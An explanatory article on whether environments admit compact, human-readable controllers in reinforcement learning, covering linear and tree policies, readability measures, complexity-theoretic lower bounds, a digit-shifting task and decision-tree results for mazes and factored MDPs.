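# How the Structure of an Environment Determines Whether a Transparent Controller Can Exist

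## What makes a controller transparent?

A controller is a rule that sets what a machine does next based on what it has sensed. It is transparent when a person can read it and use it to predict the machine's actions. A thermostat's controller is transparent because its whole rule is to turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The controller of a walking robot or a game-playing program is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that uses numbers, often millions of them, set by an automatic training process. An engineer can print all of those numbers and still have no idea what the machine will do. Transparent controllers are known for some tasks but not for others.

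Most research on the subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent is the program or robot that acts. The state is everything about the environment that affects its future, and the observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A controller is called a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action.

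A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces in one model. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write it as (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an MDP the agent sees the whole state, so a policy needs no memory.

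### A policy small enough to work by hand

In MountainCar, a standard practice problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, where a flag marks the goal. The car has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. The state is two numbers, position (the valley floor is near −0.5, the flag at 0.5) and velocity (at most 0.07 in either direction, positive to the right). The three actions are push left, do nothing and push right. Each step subtracts one point from the score until the car reaches the flag. A single photograph of the car would be an incomplete observation of the state because it leaves out the velocity.

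Kohler and colleagues publish a linear policy for this task. They obtained it by distillation, which means training a simple policy to imitate a complex one, here a neural network. Each action's score is a weighted sum of position p and velocity v plus a constant, and the car takes the action with the highest score.

| Action | Score | At p = −0.5, v = 0.02 | At p = −0.5, v = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
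| Push left | 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 | −0.53 | 0.71 |
| Do nothing | −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| Push right | −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The top score in the third column is 0.969 × (−0.5) − 30.830 × 0.02 + 0.575, or about −0.53. The car therefore pushes right when it rolls right through the valley and left when it rolls left through the same spot. The rule amounts to pushing in the direction of motion, which adds energy on every swing.

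That summary is close but not exact. The scores for left and right are equal along the line v = 0.044p + 0.013. "Push right" scores higher than "push left" above the line, and lower below it. At position −0.5, the line is at a velocity of about −0.009, so if the car is drifting left more slowly than that, the controller pushes right, against the car's motion. Doing nothing scores highest only when the car is moving fast to the right, for instance above about 0.048 at position 0. A reader can work out all of this, including where the summary is wrong, with school algebra.

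### Computing one action and reading the whole policy

With a linear policy, working out one action in MountainCar takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons, and reading the entire policy means reading nine numbers. The work of computing an action and the work of reading the policy grow together for linear policies, but not for every kind of policy.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used "simulatability" to mean that a person can take a model and its input and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton distinguished two versions of this idea, one about the computation behind a single output and one about the total size of the model. These two quantities can differ greatly in a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each test usually compares one variable with a threshold, and every path ends in a leaf that names an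 action. In a full tree of depth 10, choosing an action takes ten comparisons, but the tree holds 1,023 tests. At depth 20, choosing an action takes twenty comparisons, but the tree holds more than a million tests, which would take about twelve days to read at one test per second without stopping.

A reader can check a past decision by tracing one path through the policy, but predicting what the machine will do in new situations requires reading something closer to the whole policy. Lipton concluded that no class of model is inherently transparent, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

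### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with human subjects are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could stand in for them. They distilled trained neural networks from a public collection into about 40,000 smaller policies: linear policies, decision trees, small neural networks, and oblique trees, whose tests compare a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. They then "unfolded" the policies, rewriting them as plain Python programs in which every multiplication and comparison appears explicitly and runs in sequence. They used the size of the unfolded program in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and the time it takes to produce one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action.

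The rewriting step is necessary because in ordinary code a policy is a single call, `policy.predict(s)`, whether it has ten parameters or ten thousand, and fast numerical libraries do the arithmetic in bulk. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, those of the same class scored as almost equally "interpretable" however many parameters they had. Differences appeared once the policies were unfolded, and they matched Lipton's argument. Trees took less time per action than neural networks, but a neural network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Across tasks, the number of state variables was the best predictor of both time per action and size.

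Kohler and colleagues checked their measurements against earlier user studies, which found, for example, that people follow trees more easily than equations. They did not test the unfolded programs on people. An earlier study by Slack, Friedler and colleagues, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), comes closest to testing such a proxy directly. They recruited 1,000 people online to run three kinds of model by hand: decision trees, logistic regressions (a weighted sum converted into a yes or a no) and neural networks with a single hidden layer of three units. Of the 930 respondents who passed the checks, 717 got the tree's output right, 592 the regression's and 556 the network's, where guessing would have given about 465. When asked what would happen if one input changed slightly, 719 were right about the tree and 499 about the network, the latter being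 statistically no better than guessing.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performs on each input. For example, a path to depth 5 in a tree takes 17 operations and a path to depth 10 takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, both when they ran a model and when they judged the effect of a changed input. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. A count of operations, and probably also a time per action, is therefore a fair guide to how long a person will need, but a weaker guide to whether the person will get the answer right. The models in this experiment were yes-or-no classifiers, not policies, but a small study of policies by Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, had results consistent with this. They gave 15 people policies for cart-pole,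 the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Participants worked faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the task easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

### Variables that mean something

Slack and colleagues named their variables a, b, c and so on to keep people's prior knowledge from affecting the results. People could still do the arithmetic. The largest gap in any measure based on bytes and seconds is that a person can carry out a calculation correctly without learning anything about what the machine is responding to. Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and points out that models with anonymous inputs do not qualify.

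Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) built trees of both sorts in *ReShap*. For the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they had a neural network compress the screen into 16 numbers and then fitted a decision tree to those numbers. One path through the tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. For LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, the inputs are physical quantities. A path of the same length fires the main engine when the craft is descending, is not rotating too fast in one direction and is descending faster than a second threshold. Only the lander's path gives a reason that a pilot could dispute. The Ms. Pac-Man path does not refer to ghosts or pellets, and the network that produces the 16 numbers remains opaque, a problem that Qian and colleagues acknowledge. They also had 50 people trace the Ms. Pac-Man tree, but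 success at that task would show only that people can follow thresholds, not that they understand the play. In addition, the printed trees stop at depth three for legibility, while the reported scores came from the full trees.

Transparency also depends on the policy's format and on the reader. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) showed 231 people the same policy for driving a car on a highway, each in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a program of if-else statements, a plain text description, or a tidied version of that text. Participants predicted the car's next moves in four short clips, before and after they saw the policy. With the policy available, the tree group got about one more clip right than the text groups did, yet participants rated the tidied text as more useful than the tree. Among people with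 little computer science experience, the tidied text did relatively better against the tree and the program, and one participant found the program "functionally useless". Unfolding would turn all four formats into nearly the same Python file, so size and running time would not distinguish them.

Researchers have also begun to replace the human reader with a language model that tries to predict a system's outputs from an explanation. This is inexpensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can make its predictions without relying on the explanation. A correct prediction is then weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

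### Existence, findability and readability

People who claim that a task "needs" a neural network often conflate three questions: whether a short, good policy exists, whether any known method can find it, and whether a person can understand it.

Failing to find a good decision tree for a task does not prove that none exists, as results on cart-pole show. Silva and colleagues first fitted an ordinary decision tree to the recorded actions of their best model, and it averaged 66.3 points out of a possible 500. They also trained a "soft" tree directly on the task. Its tests give graded answers, so gradual adjustment can improve the whole tree at once. After they converted it into an ordinary tree with yes-or-no tests, it averaged 499.5.

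*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows a weakness of imitation on a grid world called frozen lake. VIPER, a method for distilling a policy into a tree, copies a teacher that often passes through the right-hand part of the grid. The small tree it builds cannot reproduce everything the teacher does and never reaches that part, so it wastes some of its few leaves covering it. Given enough computing time, a method that optimises the small tree directly, without a teacher, puts the leaves where the tree's own path goes and finds a better policy of limited size. Poor results from distillation are therefore weak evidence that no transparent controller exists.

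Readability can fail even when the other two criteria are met. A standard algorithm found the full Ms. Pac-Man tree of Qian and colleagues, and the tree scored almost exactly the same as the neural policy it imitates. But the tree is still hard to read, because it tests inputs such as "feature 13", a label that doesn't tell the reader what the input measures.

"Compact" also has no meaning without a representation language (the vocabulary for writing the policy) and an acceptable loss of performance. Given both, we can ask whether the language contains a policy of at most k symbols whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. If the language includes `policy.predict` as a single word, every policy is one line long. The MountainCar policy takes nine numbers as a linear map. Its boundary between left and right is a sloping line, which an oblique tree can represent with one test.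 An ordinary tree tests position and velocity separately, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase, and each extra step requires more tests. But if any policy that gets the car to the flag is acceptable, the tree can test only the sign of the velocity. A proof that a task has no compact policy likewise holds for a particular language, and a richer one may contain a short policy.

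## Can a task be proved to have no compact policy?

Some tasks can be proved to have no compact policy, although the most general proofs rest on unproved assumptions about computation. The proofs compare the length of a policy with the length of its task's description. In the tasks they cover, the environment's rules are short, but every good policy grows much faster than the description as the task gets larger.

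### Short descriptions, many states

*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of an environment with ten coins and ten actions, where action i tosses coin i. That one sentence describes the whole environment. A state is a record of which side each coin shows, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a table with the probability of every move between two states under every action would have more than ten million entries. A hundred coins can be described just as briefly, but they have about 10³⁰ states. An MDP described through variables, such as the side each coin shows, is called factored or succinct.

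A task with a huge number of states can still have a short policy. "Always toss coin 1" is one line however many coins there are. Proving that a task has no compact policy means showing that no short description of any kind would work, so the proof needs a representation language that can express many kinds of policy compactly. The usual choice is Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Anything a computer can compute in reasonable time can also be computed by a circuit of reasonable size, so compact decision trees, linear maps and neural networks all have compact circuits.

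"Compact" is defined generously here as well. A circuit counts as compact if its size is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of variables. Exponential growth is much faster. At n = 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while n³ is a million. A circuit with a million gates would still count as compact in these proofs, although nobody could read it.

### Tasks without a small circuit

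Computer scientists already knew that computing a good policy for a factored MDP can take an impractically long time. This does not settle whether a compact policy exists, because an answer can be hard to compute and still be short. Liberatore's extreme example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can answer it for all programs, even though each answer is a single bit.

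Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002), in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, proved that for some tasks the short policy does not exist at all. Their tasks have n yes-or-no variables and two actions. The next value of each variable depends on the action and on a fixed number of current variables, and the reward is a linear function of the state. Their theorem has this form:

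- **Assumption:** PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. P/poly is the class of problems that have a polynomial-size circuit for each input length, however hard those circuits are to find.
- **Conclusion:** there is a fixed family of factored MDPs, one for each n, such that for any two polynomials s(n) and a(n) there are infinitely many n at which no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy earning more than 1/a(n) of the optimal expected reward.

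The second polynomial extends the theorem to policies that are far from optimal. For infinitely many n, for example, even a policy that earns only 1/n² of the best possible reward needs a circuit with more than n¹⁰ gates.

The proof uses a game between two players. Arthur can flip coins but has limited computing time. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a string x belongs to a set A. They exchange messages, and then Arthur accepts or rejects. If x belongs to A, Merlin has a strategy that always convinces Arthur, and if it doesn't, Arthur almost certainly rejects, whatever Merlin replies. Every problem in PSPACE has a game like this, by a theorem of complexity theory.

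Allender and colleagues turned Arthur into the environment and Merlin into the agent. The state is the content of Arthur's memory, the agent's actions are the bits of Merlin's messages, and Arthur's coin flips are the environment's randomness. The agent's total reward is 1 if Arthur accepts and 0 otherwise. How each bit of a computer's memory changes depends on only a few other bits, so the environment has a short description.

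Suppose that a small circuit could play Merlin well enough to earn 1/a(n) of the optimum. One could then test whether x belongs to A by running the circuit against Arthur a(n) times and answering "yes" if Arthur ever accepts. When x belongs to A, the chance that every game fails is at most (1 − 1/a(n)) raised to the power a(n), which is below 0.37. When x does not belong to A, Arthur almost never accepts. Arthur and the circuit together would therefore amount to a small circuit for A, but under the assumption some sets in PSPACE have no small circuit.

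There is only one environment for each n, so an engineer could tailor a policy to it, but no amount of preparation would produce a small good one. Allender and colleagues also note that A can be chosen so that any small circuit does badly on a non-negligible fraction of states.

Liberatore's proof uses a betting task. The agent first presses a button many times, and each press adds a random term to a logical formula. Every three terms form a clause, and each term is one of n true-or-false variables or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some setting of the variables makes at least one term true in every clause. Deciding whether such a setting exists is called 3-SAT. The agent then bets on "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and the environment sets the variables at random. The reward for betting on "unsatisfiable" is always 2. The reward for betting on "satisfiable" is 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random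 setting satisfies the formula and 1 if it does not.

Three variables have eight possible settings. If exactly one satisfies the formula, betting on "satisfiable" has an expected reward of 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875, which is more than 2. If none does, the reward is 1. The optimal policy therefore has to bet correctly on every formula, so a small circuit for the policy would also be a small circuit for 3-SAT.

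Liberatore concludes that if every succinct MDP had an optimal policy whose size was polynomial in the size of the MDP's description plus the number of steps, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The first level of this hierarchy, called NP, contains problems such as 3-SAT, which ask whether there is an x that passes a quick check. The second level has questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y the check succeeds?", such as whether there is a plan that survives every possible objection. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every", alternating between the two. If the hierarchy collapsed to its second level, a question with fifty of these alternating phrases would always have an equivalent with only two. Complexity theorists think this is unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

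Liberatore's theorem rules out only compact policies that are exactly optimal. Allender and colleagues rule out even very poor compact approximations, and they need a weaker assumption. They assume that PSPACE has no small circuits, which follows from Liberatore's assumption that NP has none, because PSPACE contains NP.

Widely held assumptions about computation can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the new algorithm. Its running time is less than exponential but still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not contradict the assumptions behind these two theorems.

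Liberatore also shows that a short policy can be hard to evaluate. Deciding whether a given circuit policy earns more than a given amount of reward is about as hard as deciding whether at least half of all possible settings of a formula's variables satisfy it. A person could predict every action of such a policy and still have no practical way to calculate how well it performs.

### A policy with 32 pieces

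Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that needs no unproved assumption and is small enough to work by hand. The state s is a single number from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and there are two actions. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The dynamics are:

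- Action 0: the next state is 2s mod 1.
- Action 1: the next state is 2s + 2⁻ᴴ mod 1.

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The graph of each rule has at most three straight pieces. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever s is at least 1/2, and a small penalty each time it takes action 1. For H = 4, the discount factor γ is 0.75 and the penalty is about 0.21.

In binary, doubling a number shifts its digits one place to the left, and mod 1 drops the digit that crosses the point. The reward is the first digit after the point. Action 1 also adds 1 to digit H of the next state, and that digit becomes the reward H steps after the action. The agent should therefore make it a 1. Because the shift moves digit H + 1 of the current state into position H, the agent takes action 0 if that digit is already 1 and action 1 if it is 0.

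Here is the optimal policy for H = 4, starting from 0.6875:

| Step | State | Binary | Fifth digit | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6875 | 0.10110 | 0 | 1 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | 0.01110 | 0 | 1 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.11110 | 0 | 1 | 0.9375 |

From then on the state stays at 0.9375 and the agent collects the reward at every step. Its discounted total, after charges, is about 2.41. An agent that always took action 0 would run out of 1s after four steps and end with about 1.98.

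If the agent starts at 0.71875 instead (0.10111 in binary), the fifth digit is 1 and the best action is 0. The two starting points are 1/32 apart. The best action switches every 1/32 along the whole line, so the policy has 32 pieces. In general it has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is about two million for H = 20. A decision tree that compares s with thresholds needs a leaf for every piece.

Settling for a slightly worse policy does not help much. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. So no neural network with a fixed number of layers and a width polynomial in H can reach 92% once H is large enough. The theorem gives a rate of growth, so it doesn't determine the number of pieces for a small case like H = 4. It also doesn't rule out networks whose number of layers grows with H,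 because each extra layer can multiply the number of pieces. Dong and colleagues tried such a network and found it hard to train even on a toy problem, which is a difficulty in finding a policy rather than in representing one.

In Python, the same optimal policy takes one line:

`action = 1 if int(s * 2**(H + 1)) % 2 == 0 else 0`

For s = 0.6875 and H = 4, the product is 22, which is even, so the action is 1. The line of Python stays the same length when H is 20 or 100. Python has powers and remainders, so it can pick out a digit directly, while a tree of thresholds has to list every interval in which that digit is 0. But the short rule needs a very precise reading of the state, because at H = 20 an error of one part in two million can reverse the action.

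### Short to write, long to run

The one-line rule exists because Dong and colleagues built their environment out of digit shifts. Most tasks have no known rule like this, but they may still have a short policy that consists of a model and a planner. The model describes how the environment responds to actions. The planner uses the model to simulate the consequences of different actions and picks the action with the best result. Programs that play board games by search are a familiar example.

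Any task with a short description and a limited number of steps has a short but extremely slow optimal policy, which simulates every possible course of events and takes the first action of the best plan. This includes the tasks of Allender and colleagues and of Liberatore. Their theorems rule out small circuits for these tasks. A circuit needs separate gates for the steps of its computation, so a small circuit is also fast, and the theorems therefore rule out only policies that are both short and fast.

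The digit-shifting task shows how the trade works. A Q-function gives the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and acts optimally afterwards. An agent with the exact Q-function can just pick the action with the higher value. Alternatively, it can simulate k steps with the model and apply a simpler Q-function to the states it reaches. Dong and colleagues proved that a Q-function with 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is then enough for optimal play. For H = 10 the numbers are:

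| Steps simulated (k) | Pieces in the stored Q-function | Action sequences to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

Each simulated step halves what the agent has to store and doubles what it has to compute. A person could read the whole policy in the last row within minutes: two short rules for the dynamics, a reward, a two-piece function and an instruction to try every sequence. But working out a single action by hand would mean applying the dynamics 2,046 times, which takes nearly six hours at ten seconds each. Unfolding the program as Kohler and colleagues do would reveal this computation, since it would write out every simulated step. Approximate planners save time by trying only a sample of the sequences, but if the sample is random, a reader also has to know which sequences the planner drew.

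Better programming cannot always reduce the computation a policy needs. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) treat policies as computer programs below a fixed length and compare different limits on their running time. They prove that, if the gap between two time limits is large enough, there is an MDP whose optimal policy runs within the longer limit while every policy within the shorter limit does arbitrarily worse. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions and builds on the time hierarchy theorems, which establish that computers can solve more problems given more time.

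Ghugare and colleagues also trained networks that apply the same block of calculations repeatedly, so they can compute for longer without extra parameters. More repetitions improved results on most of their tasks. On tasks longer than those in training, these networks also did better than ordinary networks with up to five times as many parameters. Among the robot tasks, the gains were large for puzzles and manipulation that requires long chains of reasoning, and small for navigation.

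### Models, policies and value functions

A model is often shorter than a policy, and both can be compared with the value function, which gives the best total reward an agent can expect from each state. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares models with value functions using constant-depth circuits. These circuits cannot carry out long calculations step by step, because their longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length as the input grows.

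One of their examples is a row of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the agent earns a reward whenever all the bits are 0. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can represent these rules but not the value function. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the rewarding state only if it starts with an even number of 1s. To tell whether a state has any value, a circuit has to compute this parity, and a 1984 theorem shows that no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compute it.

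The optimal policy for this task, though, is simply to flip any two 1s. If the number of 1s is even, this reaches the goal as fast as possible, and if it is odd, nothing the agent does matters. The agent can therefore act optimally without determining whether it will succeed. Parity is also hard only for this restricted language, since a short program with a loop can count the 1s.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that constant-depth neural networks can represent the value functions that Zhu and colleagues use to separate models from values, so they built tasks with wider gaps. In one, the state contains a logical formula. The agent can give up at the start for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and earn 1 if the formula is true. The model is simple, but the optimal first move depends on whether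 the formula is satisfiable, so computing the policy is as hard as 3-SAT.

In the other task, the state contains a Boolean circuit, and the agent chooses which gate to evaluate next. It earns a reward once the output gate evaluates to 1. A good policy is to evaluate any gate whose inputs are known, but the value of the starting state depends on the circuit's final output, which may take a long chain of steps to compute.

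| Task | Model | Optimal policy | Optimal value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shifting (Dong and colleagues) | At most three pieces per action | 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces | A fractal |
| Flipping pairs of bits (Zhu and colleagues) | Small constant-depth circuit | Flip any two 1s | No small constant-depth circuit |
| Satisfying a formula (Feng and Zhong) | Small constant-depth circuit | As hard as 3-SAT | As hard as 3-SAT |
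| Evaluating a circuit (Feng and Zhong) | Small constant-depth circuit | Small constant-depth circuit | As hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time |

Feng and Zhong propose a hierarchy in which models are the easiest to represent, policies come next and value functions are the hardest. The ordering of policies and value functions is fairly general, because anyone who has the Q-function can get the policy by comparing the values of the available actions. With a small number of actions, the policy is therefore never much harder to compute than the Q-function. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a paper on training language models, infers from the last row of the table that estimating value may take more sequential reasoning than a shallow network can do in one pass.

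Sometimes, however, a policy is simpler than a model. Dong and colleagues note that parts of the state can behave in arbitrarily complicated ways without affecting the reward. A thermostat's environment includes the weather, which is very hard to model, but its policy needs only two temperatures. For tasks like this, replacing an explicit policy with a model and a planner would make the controller longer.

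Zhu and colleagues also looked for the gap between models and Q-functions in five standard simulated robot tasks. They trained small networks of the same size to approximate the dynamics, the reward and the Q-function, and the error was largest for the Q-function in all five tasks. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, because the Q-functions treated as optimal came from a learning algorithm. The experiment also did not measure how hard the policies were to represent.

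### From worst cases to ordinary tasks

In most of these constructions, the difficulty comes from a mathematical problem encoded in the state. Feng and Zhong argue that their formula task resembles driving because the formula stands for fixed conditions, such as roads and weather, and the variables stand for what the car controls. The resemblance is only in format, since they give no evidence that road and weather conditions create problems as hard as 3-SAT. A driver can also do well without driving optimally.

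Dong and colleagues tested whether complex policies also arise without careful design. They generated 1,000 random one-dimensional environments with at most four linear pieces per action and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated environments with dynamics that fluctuated more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Complex policies can therefore arise in environments that weren't built by hand, though they were the exception in the fully random ones.

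In one of these environments, the optimal policy had 765 pieces. A standard learning algorithm failed to find a near-optimal policy even with a network of 16,384 hidden units, whereas planning three steps ahead was enough. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to limits on what the network can represent. However, a network of that size can represent a function with more than 16,000 pieces, far more than the policy needs, although fewer than the roughly 40,000 in the exact Q-function. The failure may therefore be due as much to how the network was trained as to what it can represent.

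The same researchers also looked for realistic environments in which large networks cannot represent a good Q-function, and found none. They tried a simulated humanoid, a robot hand that turns a cube, and several robot-arm tasks. In each one, a sufficiently large network matched the best known performance.

If a trained network of moderate size already performs a task well, that network is a compact policy in the sense that Allender and colleagues use, so their theorem cannot explain why nobody has found a readable policy for the task. The theorems separate polynomial size from anything larger, while a person can follow perhaps a few pages. A policy with n³ gates counts as compact, but for a task with 1,000 variables that is a billion gates. None of these results determines whether a task that a large network can handle also has a policy that fits on a page.

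Whether a task has a compact policy depends more on the shape of the policy than on the number of states. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, studies the boundaries at which the best action changes. MountainCar has infinitely many states, but a single sloping line separates "push left" from "push right" over most of them. The digit-shifting task has only one state variable, but its boundary consists of 31 points when H = 4 and about two million when H = 20. Pokou shows that in sufficiently regular problems, such as those where the best action changes at a few thresholds, the boundary's complexity determines how much information is needed to reconstruct the policy. The theory assumes this regularity, so it cannot identify which tasks have it.

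## What structure guarantees a compact policy?

For some tasks, the environment's rules alone guarantee that a short policy exists. The classic example is linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and costs are quadratic, so the best policy is always a linear map. Similar results hold for mazes with box-shaped obstacles, and weaker ones for tasks in which most variables depend little on each other.

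### Mazes with box-shaped obstacles

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, study an agent that moves between whole-number points in d dimensions. Each action changes one coordinate by 1 and carries a penalty of 1. The maze contains k obstacles, which are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and an agent that tries to enter one stays where it is. Mansour and colleagues prove that every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree with depth at most a constant multiple of log k + 2ᵈ. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a constant.

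The maze has infinitely many states, so the proof first reduces it to a finite number of places. In two dimensions, it extends every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane and draws two more lines through the goal. The lines cut the plane into rectangular cells and cross at points that Mansour and colleagues call corners. Because the sides of the obstacles lie on these lines, each cell is either entirely inside an obstacle or entirely free. The agent can move between any two points in a free cell without hitting an obstacle.

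The proof then shows that an agent can travel from corner to corner without taking extra steps. On any shortest path, let p be the last point at which the path reaches a new line. Between p and the goal, the path stays within one cell. Let c be the corner that lies on the same new line as p and matches the goal in every other coordinate. Going from p to the goal through c takes as many steps as going directly, because the agent has to cover the same distance in each coordinate and can do so in any order. Repeating the argument on the rest of the path, with c as the goal, gives an equally short path that runs from the start to a corner of its own cell and then only between corners.

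Since there are finitely many corners, a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute each one's distance from the goal. For each corner of the agent's cell, the policy adds this distance to the agent's distance from that corner, then heads for the corner with the smallest total. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is at (0, 0). One obstacle spans 3 to 6 horizontally and −1 to 1 vertically, and the other spans 1 to 3 horizontally and −6 to −3 vertically. An agent at (2, −2) is two steps from each corner of its cell. The corner (1, −1) is two steps from the goal, (3, −1) and (1, −3) are four steps away, and (3, −3) is six. The agent heads for (1, −1) because it gives the smallest total, four steps.

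Mansour and colleagues use binary search to turn this policy into a tree. Ten obstacles in two dimensions produce at most 21 lines in each direction, which form at most 22 intervals. Each comparison halves the number of candidates, so finding the right interval takes five comparisons in each direction, or ten to locate the cell. Choosing among four corners takes three more, each discarding the worse of two. Choosing an action therefore takes about thirteen comparisons, and the agent needs this search only once, because the tree can store which corner follows which.

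The numbers for ten obstacles grow quickly with the dimension:

| Dimensions | Comparisons to locate the cell | Comparisons to choose a corner | Cells (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 484 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 10,648 |
| 6 | 30 | 63 | 113 million |
| 10 | 50 | 1,023 | 27 trillion |

The second column grows as d log k, which the theorem shortens to log k, though the two are equivalent only if d is fixed. The third column grows because a cell in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. Mansour and colleagues suggest that mazes could also model drug doses in intensive care, with dose limits as obstacles. If each drug is one dimension, one decision for a patient on ten drugs would take more than a thousand comparisons.

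Mansour and colleagues conclude that mazes have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They measure interpretability by the depth of the tree, which is the work of computing one action. In two or three dimensions, a person could do that work in a few minutes, but reading the whole policy takes much more work. With ten obstacles in the plane, the tree has to cover up to 484 cells, and most cells need seven tests of their own to pick a corner (one, then two, then four, because each answer leads to a different next comparison). The tree in the proof can therefore hold roughly 3,000 tests, many of which contain precomputed distances that a reader would have to recalculate or take on trust.

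A smaller tree may exist, since neighbouring cells often share a best action. Mansour and colleagues leave open how small the tree can be. A person would probably prefer the map, which describes ten boxes and a goal with 42 numbers. The policy then needs only the rule "follow a shortest route through the corners". This combination of a model and a planner is short but slow to work through by hand.

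The theorem also covers mazes where every move has the same probability of failing and leaving the agent in place. Such failures lengthen every route by the same factor, so the best route stays the best. The theorem does not cover other kinds of randomness, such as a wind that pushes the agent sideways.

### Variables that affect few others

Many tasks have dozens of variables but few connections between them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Its state consists of its location (one of five), the laboratory's tidiness (one of five levels) and four yes-or-no facts: whether mail is waiting, whether the robot is carrying mail, whether the user has asked for coffee and whether the robot is carrying coffee. A policy written as a table would need a row for each of the 400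 possible states.

Boutilier and colleagues write the policy as a tree instead. One branch covers every state in which the user wants coffee and the robot has it. On this branch, the robot delivers the coffee if it is in the office, picks up the mail if it is in the mailroom and mail is waiting, and otherwise moves towards the office. The instruction to deliver the coffee covers 20 states because it applies however tidy the laboratory is and wherever the mail is.

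The environment's rules are short for the same reason. With n yes-or-no variables, a full table of one action's effects has 2²ⁿ entries. If the next value of each variable depends on at most m current variables, and the action affects each variable independently, n × 2ᵐ probabilities are enough. For 20 variables that each depend on three current variables, that means 160 numbers instead of about a trillion.

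Planning backwards from a goal shows how short rules can produce a short policy. In a version of the example without locations, the goal is to have no unmet coffee request and no mail waiting. One working plan is to get coffee, pick up the mail, deliver the coffee and deliver the mail. The last three steps succeed from any state where the robot has coffee and mail is waiting. The full plan succeeds from any state where mail is waiting. Each of these conditions involves only one or two variables, so the planner never has to list states individually.

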